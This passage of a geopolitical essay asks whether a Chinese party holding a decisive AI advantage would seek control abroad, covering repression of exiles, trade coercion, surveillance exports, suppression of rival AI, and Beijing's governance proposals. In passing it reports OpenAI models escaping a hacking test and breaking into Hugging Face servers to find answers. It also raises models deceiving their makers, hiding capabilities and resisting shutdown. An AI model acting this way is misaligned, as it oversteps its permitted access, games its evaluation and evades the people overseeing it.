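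The Senkakus would be the most dangerous of these. Nobody lives on them, but the 1960 alliance treaty obliges the United States to help Japan defend territory under Japanese administration, as Fravel notes in an essay on the dispute. If the United States had just let Taiwan fall, Japan might decide it needed its own nuclear weapons. China would then expect its position against Japan to get worse, which is when it has usually chosen to fight.

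## Would a party seeking only security still exert control abroad?

A government can decide that its survival depends on what happens in other countries. Soviet leaders sent tanks into Czechoslovakia in 1968 largely because they feared its reforms would spread. Yet both camps tend to treat regime security and foreign domination as alternatives. Panickssery describes a party that nobody could remove as if it would be nearly harmless to foreigners, while people who fear domination look for signs that the party wants more than its own survival.

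A party that cared only about staying in power might still want to silence exiles and foreign critics, keep friendly autocrats in office, and stop others from building AI that could threaten it. It already pursues exiles. Chinese companies sell surveillance equipment to autocrats, though people disagree about why. Blocking rival AI projects would be new, and only a decisive AI advantage would make it feasible against strong countries.

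### Pursuing exiles

In May 2024 Jiang Shengda, a Chinese artist living in Paris, was about to address a protest against a visit by Xi when his mother rang from Beijing. He guessed that the police had made her call, and he didn't pick up. He later learned that officers had demanded to meet his father outside that night. Jiang told ICIJ that the police had put the same pressure on the families of others in his group, and that some of those members had quit. This is an example of transnational repression, in which a government surveils, intimidates or punishes people outside its borders.

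ICIJ and its partners interviewed 105 targets in 23 countries. Half said that Chinese police or state security officers had harassed their relatives, 60 believed that someone had followed or spied on them for Beijing, and 22 reported threats or assaults by party supporters. The reporters sought out people with such experiences, so these figures don't show how common the treatment is among Chinese people abroad. ICIJ also compared the accounts with internal documents, and this comparison is better evidence that the treatment is policy. A 2013 police presentation from Xinjiang lists 18 ways to control troublesome people, including working on them through their families and cutting off their income. Officers wrote it for use inside China, but the methods closely match what the exiles described. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations groundless.

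*Collaboration and Resistance*, a report for the American advocacy group Freedom House (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), records 1,375 direct, physical incidents, such as assaults, detentions and deportations, worldwide between 2014 and 2025. China is responsible for 319 of them, nearly a quarter and more than any other country, according to ICIJ's *‘Escalating efforts’*. The count excludes pressure on relatives, so Jiang's case would not appear in it.

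At least 54 governments have tried to silence critics abroad, including those of Benin, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. None of these three could hope to dominate its region, let alone the world. Fear of its critics can therefore be enough to make a government pursue them across borders, even if it has no ambition to dominate other countries.

China can get more help from foreign governments than most of the others can. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than a decade, although other countries had offered to take them. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said the deportation avoided "retaliation from China". The United States later restricted visas for the officials responsible, a light penalty compared with what Thailand could lose in Chinese trade and tourism. Democracies have helped in smaller ways. ICIJ (2025) found that local police had infringed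 protesters' rights during at least seven of Xi's 31 foreign trips between 2019 and 2024.

AI would reduce the labor this work takes. People now have to read what exiles post, identify them in photographs of protests and find their relatives, and software could do most of that in any language. The Congressional Research Service's *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* quotes an American intelligence assessment that predicted governments would use generative AI in this way. Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat whom China detained for nearly three years, told ICIJ that the party hasn't changed but does more because its capabilities have grown.

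OscarD's argument that a secure party would worry less about dissent also applies to exiles. So does the objection that the party might silence them anyway, because doing so would take almost no effort.

### Punishing foreign speech

Beijing can't pressure most foreign companies and governments by threatening relatives in China, so it uses trade. Cha, Kim and Lim collected more than 600 cases of economic pressure on states, companies and individuals for their 2026 book *China's Weaponization of Trade*. One reviewer, who puts the total at more than 500, counts 475 companies among the targets but only 18 governments. *Measuring Chinese economic sanctions 1949–2020* (Zhang and Shanks, 2025) identifies 135 episodes in which China used or threatened sanctions, and 88 in which other countries did so against China. More than 70 percent of these cases were missing from earlier datasets. Cases are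 hard to identify partly because China often acts informally, for instance by holding goods at customs without admitting the reason.

Companies often give in before Beijing has done anything. In 2018, for example, the clothing chain Gap apologised for a T-shirt with a map of China that left out Taiwan. Companies may be conceding more than they need to. Consumer boycotts in China became more frequent after 2016, according to a Swedish study reported in The Japan Times (2022). Hugo Boss and Burberry angered Chinese shoppers with statements about Xinjiang. Hugo Boss apologised and Burberry declined to comment, but neither lost much in sales.

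It is less clear that the pressure works on governments. Cha (2023) told Congress that South Korea and Germany stayed silent about Hong Kong's security law after China had punished a Korean company and banned German pork. The German example is wrong, because China banned the pork in September 2020, more than two months after the law took effect and after Berlin had suspended its extradition treaty with Hong Kong. The ban followed Germany's discovery of African swine fever in a wild boar.

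Xue Gong, writing for the Singapore research school RSIS, lists several cases in which Chinese pressure failed. China couldn't stop South Korea from hosting an American missile-defence system or Lithuania from letting Taiwan open an office, and it couldn't make Australia drop its call for an inquiry into Covid. In January 2026, China restricted exports to Japan of goods with military uses, after Japan's prime minister spoke about a possible role in a war over Taiwan. Gong doesn't expect Japan to back down. She thinks the restrictions are really aimed at other countries, which see Japan being punished and keep quiet. This is plausible but hard to test, because a minister who decides not to mention Taiwan leaves no record of that decision.

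MERICS (2022), a German research institute, found that Beijing was punishing foreigners more often than in 2010, and for conduct beyond its traditional red lines. Medeiros and Polk (2025) describe laws and regulations, developed since 2018, for penalizing specific companies and countries. So even if the party wants only security, it already tries to influence what foreigners publish and whom they invite.

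China's leverage comes from selling what other countries can't easily buy elsewhere. It refines about 91 percent of the world's rare earths, the metals used in many magnets, but Japan has reduced its dependence by stockpiling and finding other suppliers. A country that ran its hospitals and power grid on Chinese AI would find it much harder to switch if no other supplier's AI were nearly as good.

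### Selling surveillance to autocrats

A party worried about its own rule has reasons to keep other autocrats in power. They hand over Chinese exiles, as Kazakhstan did in the 1990s, and their downfall might encourage people in China to challenge the party. The Miller Center's *The Irony of China* adds that the American-led order put real pressure on China to democratise, and that the party is now trying to change that order. This would be easier if more governments were friendly to the party.

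The best data come from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), the economists who studied facial recognition and protest in China. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021 in company announcements and news reports. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. Chinese deals were split almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries, while American companies sold mostly to mature democracies.

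Richer countries buy more of every advanced technology, so the economists compared surveillance AI with products such as robots and genomic equipment. By this measure, autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. American sales showed no such difference. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had restricted these sales, the first in 2018, but a weaker form of the Chinese pattern existed before then.

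The timing of the purchases suggests that autocrats wanted help controlling their own people when they most feared them. There is no sign that they wanted Chinese political ideas. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance that it bought Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases had not been rising beforehand. These countries also bought more Chinese weapons at such times, but not more of other advanced technology or more American AI. Mature democracies did not respond to unrest in this way.

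The sales are weak evidence of a plan to spread a political model. Nearly half went to mature democracies, and countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy. Commercial motives could explain most of this, since Chinese police had already paid companies to develop products that other worried governments would want. But Beraja and colleagues couldn't test whether Beijing quietly subsidises exports to autocracies, so they can't rule out a political motive.

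The equipment may help autocrats whatever the seller intended. Elections became less fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. The economists don't claim that the technology caused this, and they found a similar but less certain decline among buyers of American systems. Of the 21 countries that bought the most from China during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If the purchases made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

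With a decisive AI advantage, the party could supply a foreign ruler not only with cameras but with the automated police that Aschenbrenner imagines. Chinese engineers would probably maintain the software, and a ruler who depended on them to stay in office could hardly refuse Beijing anything important.

### A world safe for autocracy

The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has made the most influential case that the party wants to make the world safe for its kind of government, not remake it in China's image. She set out the argument in *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019), when Xi had begun to speak of offering the world a "China solution". In her more recent account, reported in APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, the party's claim to rule rests on sovereignty, security and development, which often conflict. Beijing hardly compromises on Taiwan, which matters greatly to the Chinese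 public, but has been more flexible on UN peacekeeping, which matters less to them.

Weiss thinks China makes autocracy more viable elsewhere, and more attractive when China does well. But she says its strategy "doesn't hinge on defeating democracy around the world". China now works with whoever is in office, unlike under Mao, when it armed foreign rebels. In The China Project's *Making the world safe for autocracy*, she warns that blaming China for democracy's decline can distract people from causes inside each country. The surveillance data fit this fairly well, because the demand came from rulers with problems at home.

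Edel and Shullman (2021), in *How China Exports Authoritarianism*, disagree. They point to a speech in which Xi told officials to do more to share the story of the party's success, and argue that Chinese money and technology are fuelling repression around the world. The *Journal of Democracy* essay *China's Threat to Global Democracy* objects more broadly that every state uses foreign policy to make the world safe for its own way of life, and that analysts who readily accept that ideology drives American policy resist the same idea about China's.

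The critics are right that "safe" has no obvious limit. The phrase echoes Woodrow Wilson, who said the world must be made safe for democracy when he asked Congress to declare war on Germany in 1917. A party that felt safe only if no Chinese speaker anywhere could read uncensored news would have to interfere in many countries.

The two sides describe China's part in Russia's war in Ukraine very differently. Weiss says that Beijing has held back because it fears American sanctions more than it values solidarity with another autocracy. Carr and Köhler (2025), in *Pole Positioning*, a chapter of the Munich Security Report, call China an indispensable supporter that has sent Russia $9 billion of goods with military uses. Both can be right, since China has helped Russia a great deal while avoiding the steps most likely to lose it access to Western markets. In that case, China limited its help because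 it needed those markets. A decisive AI advantage might remove that need, so China might not show the same restraint if it had one.

### The defensive aggressor

Zenobia Chan, who co-wrote the study of China's stated aims with Kang, calls China a "defensive aggressor" in her essay for Perry World House. She argues its leaders want stability but seek it in ways that frighten others. China's leaders had long worried about relying on foreign technology, and American export controls made them worry more. They pushed harder for self-reliance in fields such as AI, which Americans saw as a bid for supremacy. They also encourage American allies to keep trading with China, partly to protect China's economy, but Washington sees this as an attempt to split its alliances.

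Chan uses Panama as an example of how a third party gets drawn in. After American pressure pushed a Hong Kong company out of ports at the canal, the shipping companies Maersk and MSC temporarily took over the ports, and Beijing summoned their executives. Chan writes that Chinese leaders thought they were protecting a trade route, but the summons looked like coercion to others.

It was coercion, whatever the motive, and this is the main weakness in using her account to reassure anyone. Carr and Köhler are less charitable and read China's talk of an equal and orderly world as cover for gathering power and building a sphere of influence in Asia. Mutual fear also doesn't explain China's conduct toward Taiwan well. Some Chinese exercises near the island may be meant to deter, but Beijing also wants to change who governs it, and reassurance from Washington would not end that wish.

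A decisive AI advantage would ease the fears Chan describes, though even on Chan's account one serious fear would remain. But it would also remove the main obstacle to a Chinese sphere of influence.

### Stopping rival AI

Once the party could defeat any army and any uprising, the most likely threat to its rule would be another AI as good as its own. A rival system might break into the software that ran the police, disable Chinese weapons or help opponents organise in secret. The party would already have evidence of hostile intent, since Amodei has publicly proposed that democracies use AI to weaken autocracies from within. So even a party with no wish to govern foreigners would have a strong reason to stop them from building AI as good as its own.

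Even a party seeking only security couldn't rely on staying ahead, because spies steal model weights, researchers change jobs, and the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling. To be confident that no rival was close, the party would have to know what was happening in laboratories around the world.

The party would probably start with chips. A few companies make the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan, and all depend on machines from one Dutch manufacturer, ASML. If China controlled Taiwan's factories or could threaten ASML, it could limit how many chips each country received and demand to know where they went. It might then insist on inspectors in large data centres. If a government refused, the party could sabotage its computers, cut off its trade or, in the end, bomb the data centres.

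The inspections would also become more intrusive. Satellites can spot a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. If better methods let a small team do the same work with a few hundred chips, inspectors would have to search universities and ordinary offices, and might want to keep track of the researchers too.

Governments reasoned the same way about nuclear weapons. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, Washington proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country. The United States would have given up its own bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The Kennedy administration later considered action against China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about it in 1963. In 1969 a Soviet official asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked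 Chinese nuclear sites. Neither country attacked, and China built its arsenal.

Any leading power would feel the same temptation. Anthropic's *2028* urges Washington to deny China computing power to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it says would help democracies get favourable terms from authoritarian states. Refusing to sell chips is far milder than inspecting or bombing another country's laboratories, but it too makes the leader's safety depend on keeping the follower behind. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to go further and sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, perhaps by attacking data centres.

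The party might apply the logic more widely than an American government would, because it fears ideas as well as weapons. For example, it could see a foreign chatbot that answered questions about Tiananmen honestly in Chinese as a threat, and demand that its makers censor it, even though the chatbot posed no military danger.

The party's record with nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that it would go this far. It has tolerated them in India and North Korea, relying on deterrence instead of disarming its neighbours, and it helped Pakistan build them. If superior AI gave China equally dependable protection, it might tolerate weaker systems elsewhere, or give other countries older models on condition that they build none of their own. But the nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring. A foreign AI system might be able to overthrow the party through its own computers, which an Indian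 bomb can't do. China also had no safe way to remove India's weapons, whereas a decisive AI advantage might give it a safe way to remove rival AI systems.

A party that had a decisive AI advantage and wanted only to stay in power would, more likely than not, try to stop rivals from building comparable AI. This prediction is based only on motive and opportunity. There is no direct evidence for or against it in China's past, because the party has never led the world in AI.

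### Influence, coercion and rule

Influence, coercion and rule are kinds of control abroad that are easy to confuse, and the evidence for each differs. Influence means that others adjust their behaviour because they want Chinese trade, technology or goodwill. Coercion means that Beijing harms them, or threatens to, in order to change what they do. Rule means that the party chooses their officials, writes their laws and commands their police.

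The evidence for influence and coercion is strong. Both serve regime security and have grown along with China's power. The party would very probably use a decisive AI advantage to extend them, at least on the subjects it already punishes others over.

The records of exiles, sanctions and surveillance sales contain no evidence that the party wants to rule countries that China doesn't claim, which limits how far they can support warnings of conquest. A party seeking only security would also have little reason to rule those countries, because a frightened foreign government can deport a Uyghur or silence a newspaper without a Chinese occupation.

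A permanent Chinese ban on rival AI would make it harder to distinguish coercing other countries from ruling them. If a country's factories, hospitals and army all ran on AI, a Chinese inspector who could shut down its data centres would have more power over it than most of its ministers. The country could still hold elections, but the winners would need Beijing's permission to do much of what they had promised.

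## What do Beijing's AI policies and governance proposals reveal?

A party that wanted to stop everyone else from building powerful AI would have to build it first. In 2017 China's cabinet set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but meeting that goal would only require a lead in AI. Leaders who wanted a decisive advantage, and thought it was within reach, would probably spend far more and put up with more inconvenience to get it.

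### Does Beijing want a decisive advantage?

In 2025 Bank of America forecast that China would invest at most 700 billion yuan (about $98 billion) in AI that year, with government supplying more than half. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together planned to invest more than three times as much, mostly in data centres. The Chinese forecast, including private money, was less than half of what the state spends on internal security.

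Much of Beijing's effort goes into getting people to use AI. The "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for smart devices, AI agents and similar products to reach an adoption rate of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but sets no target for how capable the best models should be. The examples in People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) include robotic arms, smart cars and driverless mining trucks. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese leaders now care about AI far more than any other technology, but that Xi sees it as a way to improve a huge number of industries. He says Americans, by contrast, judge every new development by whether it brings AGI closer.

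Beijing's treatment of Nvidia reveals more than its plans do, because the leadership was giving up research speed to build a domestic chip industry. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy American export rules. When Washington allowed sales of a much stronger chip early in 2026, Chinese customs at first turned it away, and Beijing later approved only some purchases. A government that expected a lead of a few months to decide everything would want its laboratories to have every chip they could get.

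This is good evidence that Beijing did not think the contest would be over in a year or two. It is weaker evidence about what Beijing ultimately wants, because a government preparing for a long struggle would also want chips that Washington couldn't cut off. The sacrifice was also smaller than it looks, since Chinese laboratories can rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones.

The laboratories' stated goals are more ambitious than those in the policy documents. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was committed to building AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously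 but not superintelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. She suspects that each country expects AI to develop by the route that suits it, since China has factories and America has chips.

Some party writers do describe AI as a contest with one winner. In *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳*, published in the *People's Daily* in August, 陈 and 李 (2026) wrote that AI was increasingly "winner takes all" and that China should seize the commanding heights of the field. The two researchers, from a provincial centre for the study of Xi's thought, were describing how customers get locked into one company's products, so they meant losing markets rather than a war, though out of context they sound like Aschenbrenner. In a summary published by 光明网, *【理论学术动态导读】坚定不移探索通用人工智能发展的中国道路*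 (2026), the Tsinghua University professor Tang Jie also calls AGI a commanding height of "future industry" and admits that China is still behind. He wants more state support for AGI, and as a founder of Zhipu he would benefit from it.

Other party writers play AI down. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in *Qiushi*'s sister publication 红旗文稿, argues that AI is a tool of production, neither "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box, and warns that believing otherwise could lead to strategic misjudgement. It also names foreign control of advanced training chips as China's main bottleneck.

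Beijing is therefore trying to lead in AI and fears being shut out, but it isn't behaving as if a decisive advantage were close. American officials discuss the idea more openly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that it would be "all over" if America lost AI to China. Sheehan doubts this because nuclear specialists find it hard to believe. Beijing's emphasis on factories also reflects its limited computing power, since China has a tenth of the world's AI compute. Its leaders could change their minds quickly if they got more chips or saw an American laboratory pull away.

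### The article in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an article about an "intelligence explosion", the runaway research loop that Aschenbrenner predicts. According to jacquesthibs, its central warning was that AI could then develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

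Readers disagree about how much authority the article has. Some take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slowing down. *Qiushi* prints Xi's speeches, but it also prints essays by officials and scholars who don't speak for their superiors. Readers also disagree about how to translate *zhineng baofa*, which can mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The translation affects whether the article shows that the party has adopted a Silicon Valley theory, but it doesn't change the warning about human survival.

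The article had precedents in party media. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, discussed an accident at OpenAI. Two of the company's models had escaped from a hacking test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, apparently to look for the answers. The commentary treated loss of control as a real risk and cited the physics laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of complete loss of control. But it said refusing to develop AI was not an option, and it blamed the accident on America leaving AI to the market.

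Two months later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six main risks from AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of them was a threat to the security of China's political regime. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), thinks Beijing worries less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart. *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (Puel, 2026) likewise treats China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from preserving the party's control.

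State media also publish some views from people who would develop AI more slowly than the government would. *China Daily* interviewed one such person, who described superintelligence as a life-like entity whose thoughts people might not understand, and so might not control. The excerpts in Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development* come with a note that the views aren't necessarily the newspaper's.

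So the November article probably did not reflect a sudden change of view. It was written for party members, which makes it more credible than a speech to foreigners, though it came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen and may have been meant for Washington too. Some senior people in the party's propaganda system probably now consider the danger a respectable subject for publication. Regulations that limited how far a laboratory could automate its own research would be much better evidence that the leadership believes the danger is real.

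Belief in an intelligence explosion could also make the party more dangerous. Aschenbrenner shares that belief and concludes that the United States must be the first to build superintelligence. Chinese leaders who thought AI was only a tool of production would have no reason to seek a decisive AI advantage, while leaders who expected an intelligence explosion might try either to avoid it or to achieve it before anyone else.

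### Would a party obsessed with control hold back?

Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego who studies the party's elite, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the party is determined to control whatever might threaten it, and that this would include advanced AI. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thinks Xi would never tolerate a Chinese company building something that could overthrow the Chinese government.

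The argument starts from the party's first priority, which is to stay in power. A superintelligence that nobody could control would take power from whoever built it, so party leaders would lose at least as much as anyone else. They are also able to stop Chinese companies, as they showed when they reined in Jack Ma's businesses. If they understand the danger, self-interest should therefore lead them to forbid any system they can't control, even if they don't care about humanity or trust the United States.

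After visiting Beijing in 2023, Elon Musk said he had made this argument to Chinese officials, telling them that a superintelligence could end up running China in place of the party. He said the point seemed to resonate. Beijing issued rules for chatbots soon afterwards, but it had published a draft before Musk arrived, and the rules were mainly about what chatbots may say.

Chinese regulators have experience with that kind of control. The question bank that developers must use shows whether a model avoids forbidden subjects. Testing whether a model would deceive its makers or resist being switched off is much harder, and no laboratory can do it reliably. A party used to obedient companies might assume that a well-censored model is safe. The 红旗文稿 article says AI has no will of its own, which would imply that there is nothing to fear in such a model.

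Rivalry is the more serious objection. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 20 percent chance that a superintelligence built in China would escape and end their rule, and a 40 percent chance that Washington would use one to end it if China didn't build its own. Fear for their own survival would then push them to build it. If the two numbers were swapped, they would hold back. An American system could also escape, so they wouldn't be safe even if they stopped. The party's choice therefore depends on how it sees Washington as well as AI, and Scobell and He think it already believes Washington wants to end its rule.

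The party's conduct in 2026 fits this objection. Beijing published Chen's warnings and rejected American calls to slow down at about the same time. In the *People's Daily*, 陈 and 李 wrote that stability without speed is stagnation and that a country one step behind may lose the initiative. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow American AI safety research. If they rely on borrowing it, they may copy a dangerous ability before anyone has published a way to control it.

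The leadership also has to find out about a problem in time. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus, and local officials played down the outbreak for weeks. An engineer who saw a Chinese model hiding what it could do would face similar pressure to keep quiet if the head of the company had promised a minister a breakthrough and the city had invested in the data centre. American companies hide problems too, but OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and reporters and courts can expose companies that stay silent. In China the censors could keep a similar accident out of the news, and perhaps out of the reports that reach Xi.

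Shih and Tegmark are probably right that the party would shut down a system it recognised as uncontrollable, if it realised this early enough and didn't think an American one was about to appear. But their argument covers only AI that the party can't control. If engineers found a way to make a superintelligence obey, the same obsession with control would give the party a reason to want one.

### What the proposals commit China to

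| Step | Date | Form | Who has agreed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Chinese policy statement | Beijing issued it alone |
| Statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Joint affirmation, not a treaty | Joe Biden and Xi |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Non-binding plan | Presented by Beijing at a conference |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed July 2025, signed July 2026 | Treaty | 29 countries |
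| Channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Agreement between leaders | Trump and Xi |
| "Joint guardrails" | November 2026 | Announcement without a published text | Trump and Xi |

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road summit in Beijing. In its section on sovereignty, China tells AI suppliers to respect the laws of the countries they sell to, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's politics. These principles would protect a small country from foreign attempts to swing its election, but would also protect a government that wanted to stop foreign chatbots from discussing massacres it had committed.

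The Initiative also says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of chips and other inputs. The obvious target is the United States, which had tightened controls on chip sales to China the day before Xi announced the Initiative. Other passages call for people to keep control of AI, and for major powers to be prudent about using it in war.

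The 2025 Action Plan repeats most of these principles in 13 sections, on subjects from electricity and data to technical standards. When Li Qiang presented it, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The plan is more practical than the Initiative, as it supports two new UN bodies on AI and the sharing of open-source software. But its promise of an open flow of technology covers only "non-sensitive" resources, and China would decide what is sensitive.

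Neither document binds China. Beijing wrote both and can reinterpret them, and it gave nobody the power to inspect its laboratories or punish it for a breach.

The World AI Cooperation Organization differs in form because it rests on a treaty. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the treaty was signed in Shanghai on 16 July. The organisation will have its headquarters there, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Russia also signed, according to Sputnik's *Russia, China, 25 More States Sign Agreement to Create World AI Cooperation* (2026). By contrast, Trump rejected global regulation of AI in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

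A signed treaty usually doesn't bind a country until its government ratifies it. The day after the ceremony, a commentary by the state news agency 新华社, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), described the organisation as having come into being, but its entry into force was still unconfirmed in early December. Beijing can move quickly when it wants to, as it did in 2025, when a mediation body it founded in Hong Kong went from signature to entry into force in about three months.

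Xinhua says the organisation is meant to help developing countries speed up their AI development, improve their skills and narrow the gap with richer countries. Nothing in that description would limit what China builds or how the PLA uses it. The treaty may oblige China to pay dues, host a secretariat and run courses. In return, Beijing gets an institution based in China, most of whose members want Chinese technology.

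### Keeping the rules as the leader

Countries that trail in a technology give up very little by supporting rules that restrain the leader. In 1946 the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bomb, answered the American plan for inspections by proposing that all countries ban and destroy such weapons. Moscow would have given up almost nothing, so the proposal was weak evidence of what it would do with a bomb of its own. China's opposition to AI monopolies is weak evidence for the same reason, since Beijing would oppose them whether it wanted equality or merely time to catch up. The party's general pledge against hegemony also commits it to little, so it has the same weakness.

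The proposals are more informative when judged by what China would have to give up to keep them once it led. It would give up by far the most by keeping the clause on equal rights. To respect that clause, a party with a decisive AI advantage would have to let American laboratories carry on until they could build something able to threaten its rule. A security-minded party would probably want to ban rival AI, which would directly breach Beijing's own Initiative. Refusing to sell advanced chips to countries that recognised Taiwan would also breach it.

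But the Initiative also calls for AI to remain under human control, so a leading China could offer the excuse that foreign laboratories were unsafe. This would sit awkwardly with Zhong's criticism in July of governments that stretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above everyone else's. The party could easily ignore the contradiction, though doing so would be embarrassing.

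China already protects its lead in some technologies by restricting exports. In December 2023, two months after Xi had spoken against technological monopolies in AI, it banned the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets. In July 2025, the month of the Action Plan, it began to require licences for exporting some of its best battery technology. Neither measure breaches the Initiative, which covers only AI, and Beijing can say that Washington started the restrictions. But both measures suggest that Beijing objects to technological monopolies only when other countries hold them.

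A country leading in AI would give up less by honoring the sovereignty clause, though somebody in China already seems to be ignoring it. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably of Chinese origin, that used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, including attacks on a Taiwanese video game about resisting the party. OpenAI did not prove that the government was behind them. Beijing would also say that the clause doesn't apply, because it doesn't consider Taiwan another country.

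Helping poorer countries is the easiest of Beijing's promises to keep. Over the next five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and bring its weather-warning system to 30 countries, according to *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website (求是网). If about 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each could send about eight people a year. The courses may be useful to those who attend, but a government that planned to dominate their countries could offer the same courses just as easily.

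翟 (2026), in *在“全球合作的交响”中推动人工智能发展*, complains that technologically advanced countries write most of the rules for AI, while others supply data and markets but have little say over prices. This is a fair description of the present, but the same imbalance would exist if the leading companies were Chinese and the standards came from Shanghai, and nothing in Beijing's proposals would prevent that.

China has previously signalled restraint by accepting a limit that hurt it more than its main rival. In 1996 it stopped testing nuclear weapons after 45 tests and signed the treaty banning such tests. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 and had far more data for designing warheads without further explosions. (American officials have since accused China of small secret tests, which Beijing denies.) A comparable step in AI would be to let foreign inspectors count the chips in Chinese data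 centres, or to accept a limit on automated research that foreigners could check. None of Beijing's three proposals includes such a step.

### Giving models away

Open-weight releases look like the opposite of hoarding power, because neither the company that publishes a model nor the party can take it back. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) notes that Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 are all open and cost a fraction as much to use as comparable American models. A government intent on keeping AI from everyone else would presumably have stopped these releases.

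But the releases suit companies that are behind. Few foreigners would pay a premium for a Chinese model that trails the best American one, but many will try a free one. Free models also reduce what American companies can charge, which 周 presents as a strong challenge to their business. The companies chose this strategy themselves, though the party allows and praises it. In 2025, Alibaba gave away smaller models but did not release the weights of its largest, Qwen3-Max.

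If a model were the best in the world at something the party could use as a weapon, releasing it would signal that the party was willing to give up an advantage. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 comes close. By 周's account, it scored 84.5 on a test of finding software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and anyone can download it. If the score reflects real hacking ability, Beijing let Zhipu give foreign governments a tool that Chinese spies could have kept to themselves. But a single test is weak evidence of that ability, and officials may not have realised what they were allowing.

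The larger China's lead, the more it would lose by continuing to publish weights. With a lead of a few months, it would give up some sales and a temporary advantage in hacking. With a decisive AI advantage, it would give up that advantage over every country with enough chips to run the models on a large scale. The Action Plan's exception for sensitive technology would let Beijing stop publishing without breaking its word. Today's releases are therefore very weak evidence about whether it would share a superintelligence. If Chinese companies took the overall lead and Beijing still let them publish their best models, that would be strong evidence of restraint.

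### Promises made with Washington

Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first such statement, and China had a record of avoiding similar ones. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a non-binding blueprint on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a summit in Seoul.

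If China led in AI, it would give up almost nothing by keeping this promise. Stokes expects the party to keep AI out of nuclear decisions anyway. The statement also leaves both countries free to use AI to find submarines, choose targets or break into command networks, the uses that might make a disarming strike possible. It is some evidence that the party doesn't want a machine to start a nuclear war, but it doesn't show how the party would treat a country that it could disarm safely.

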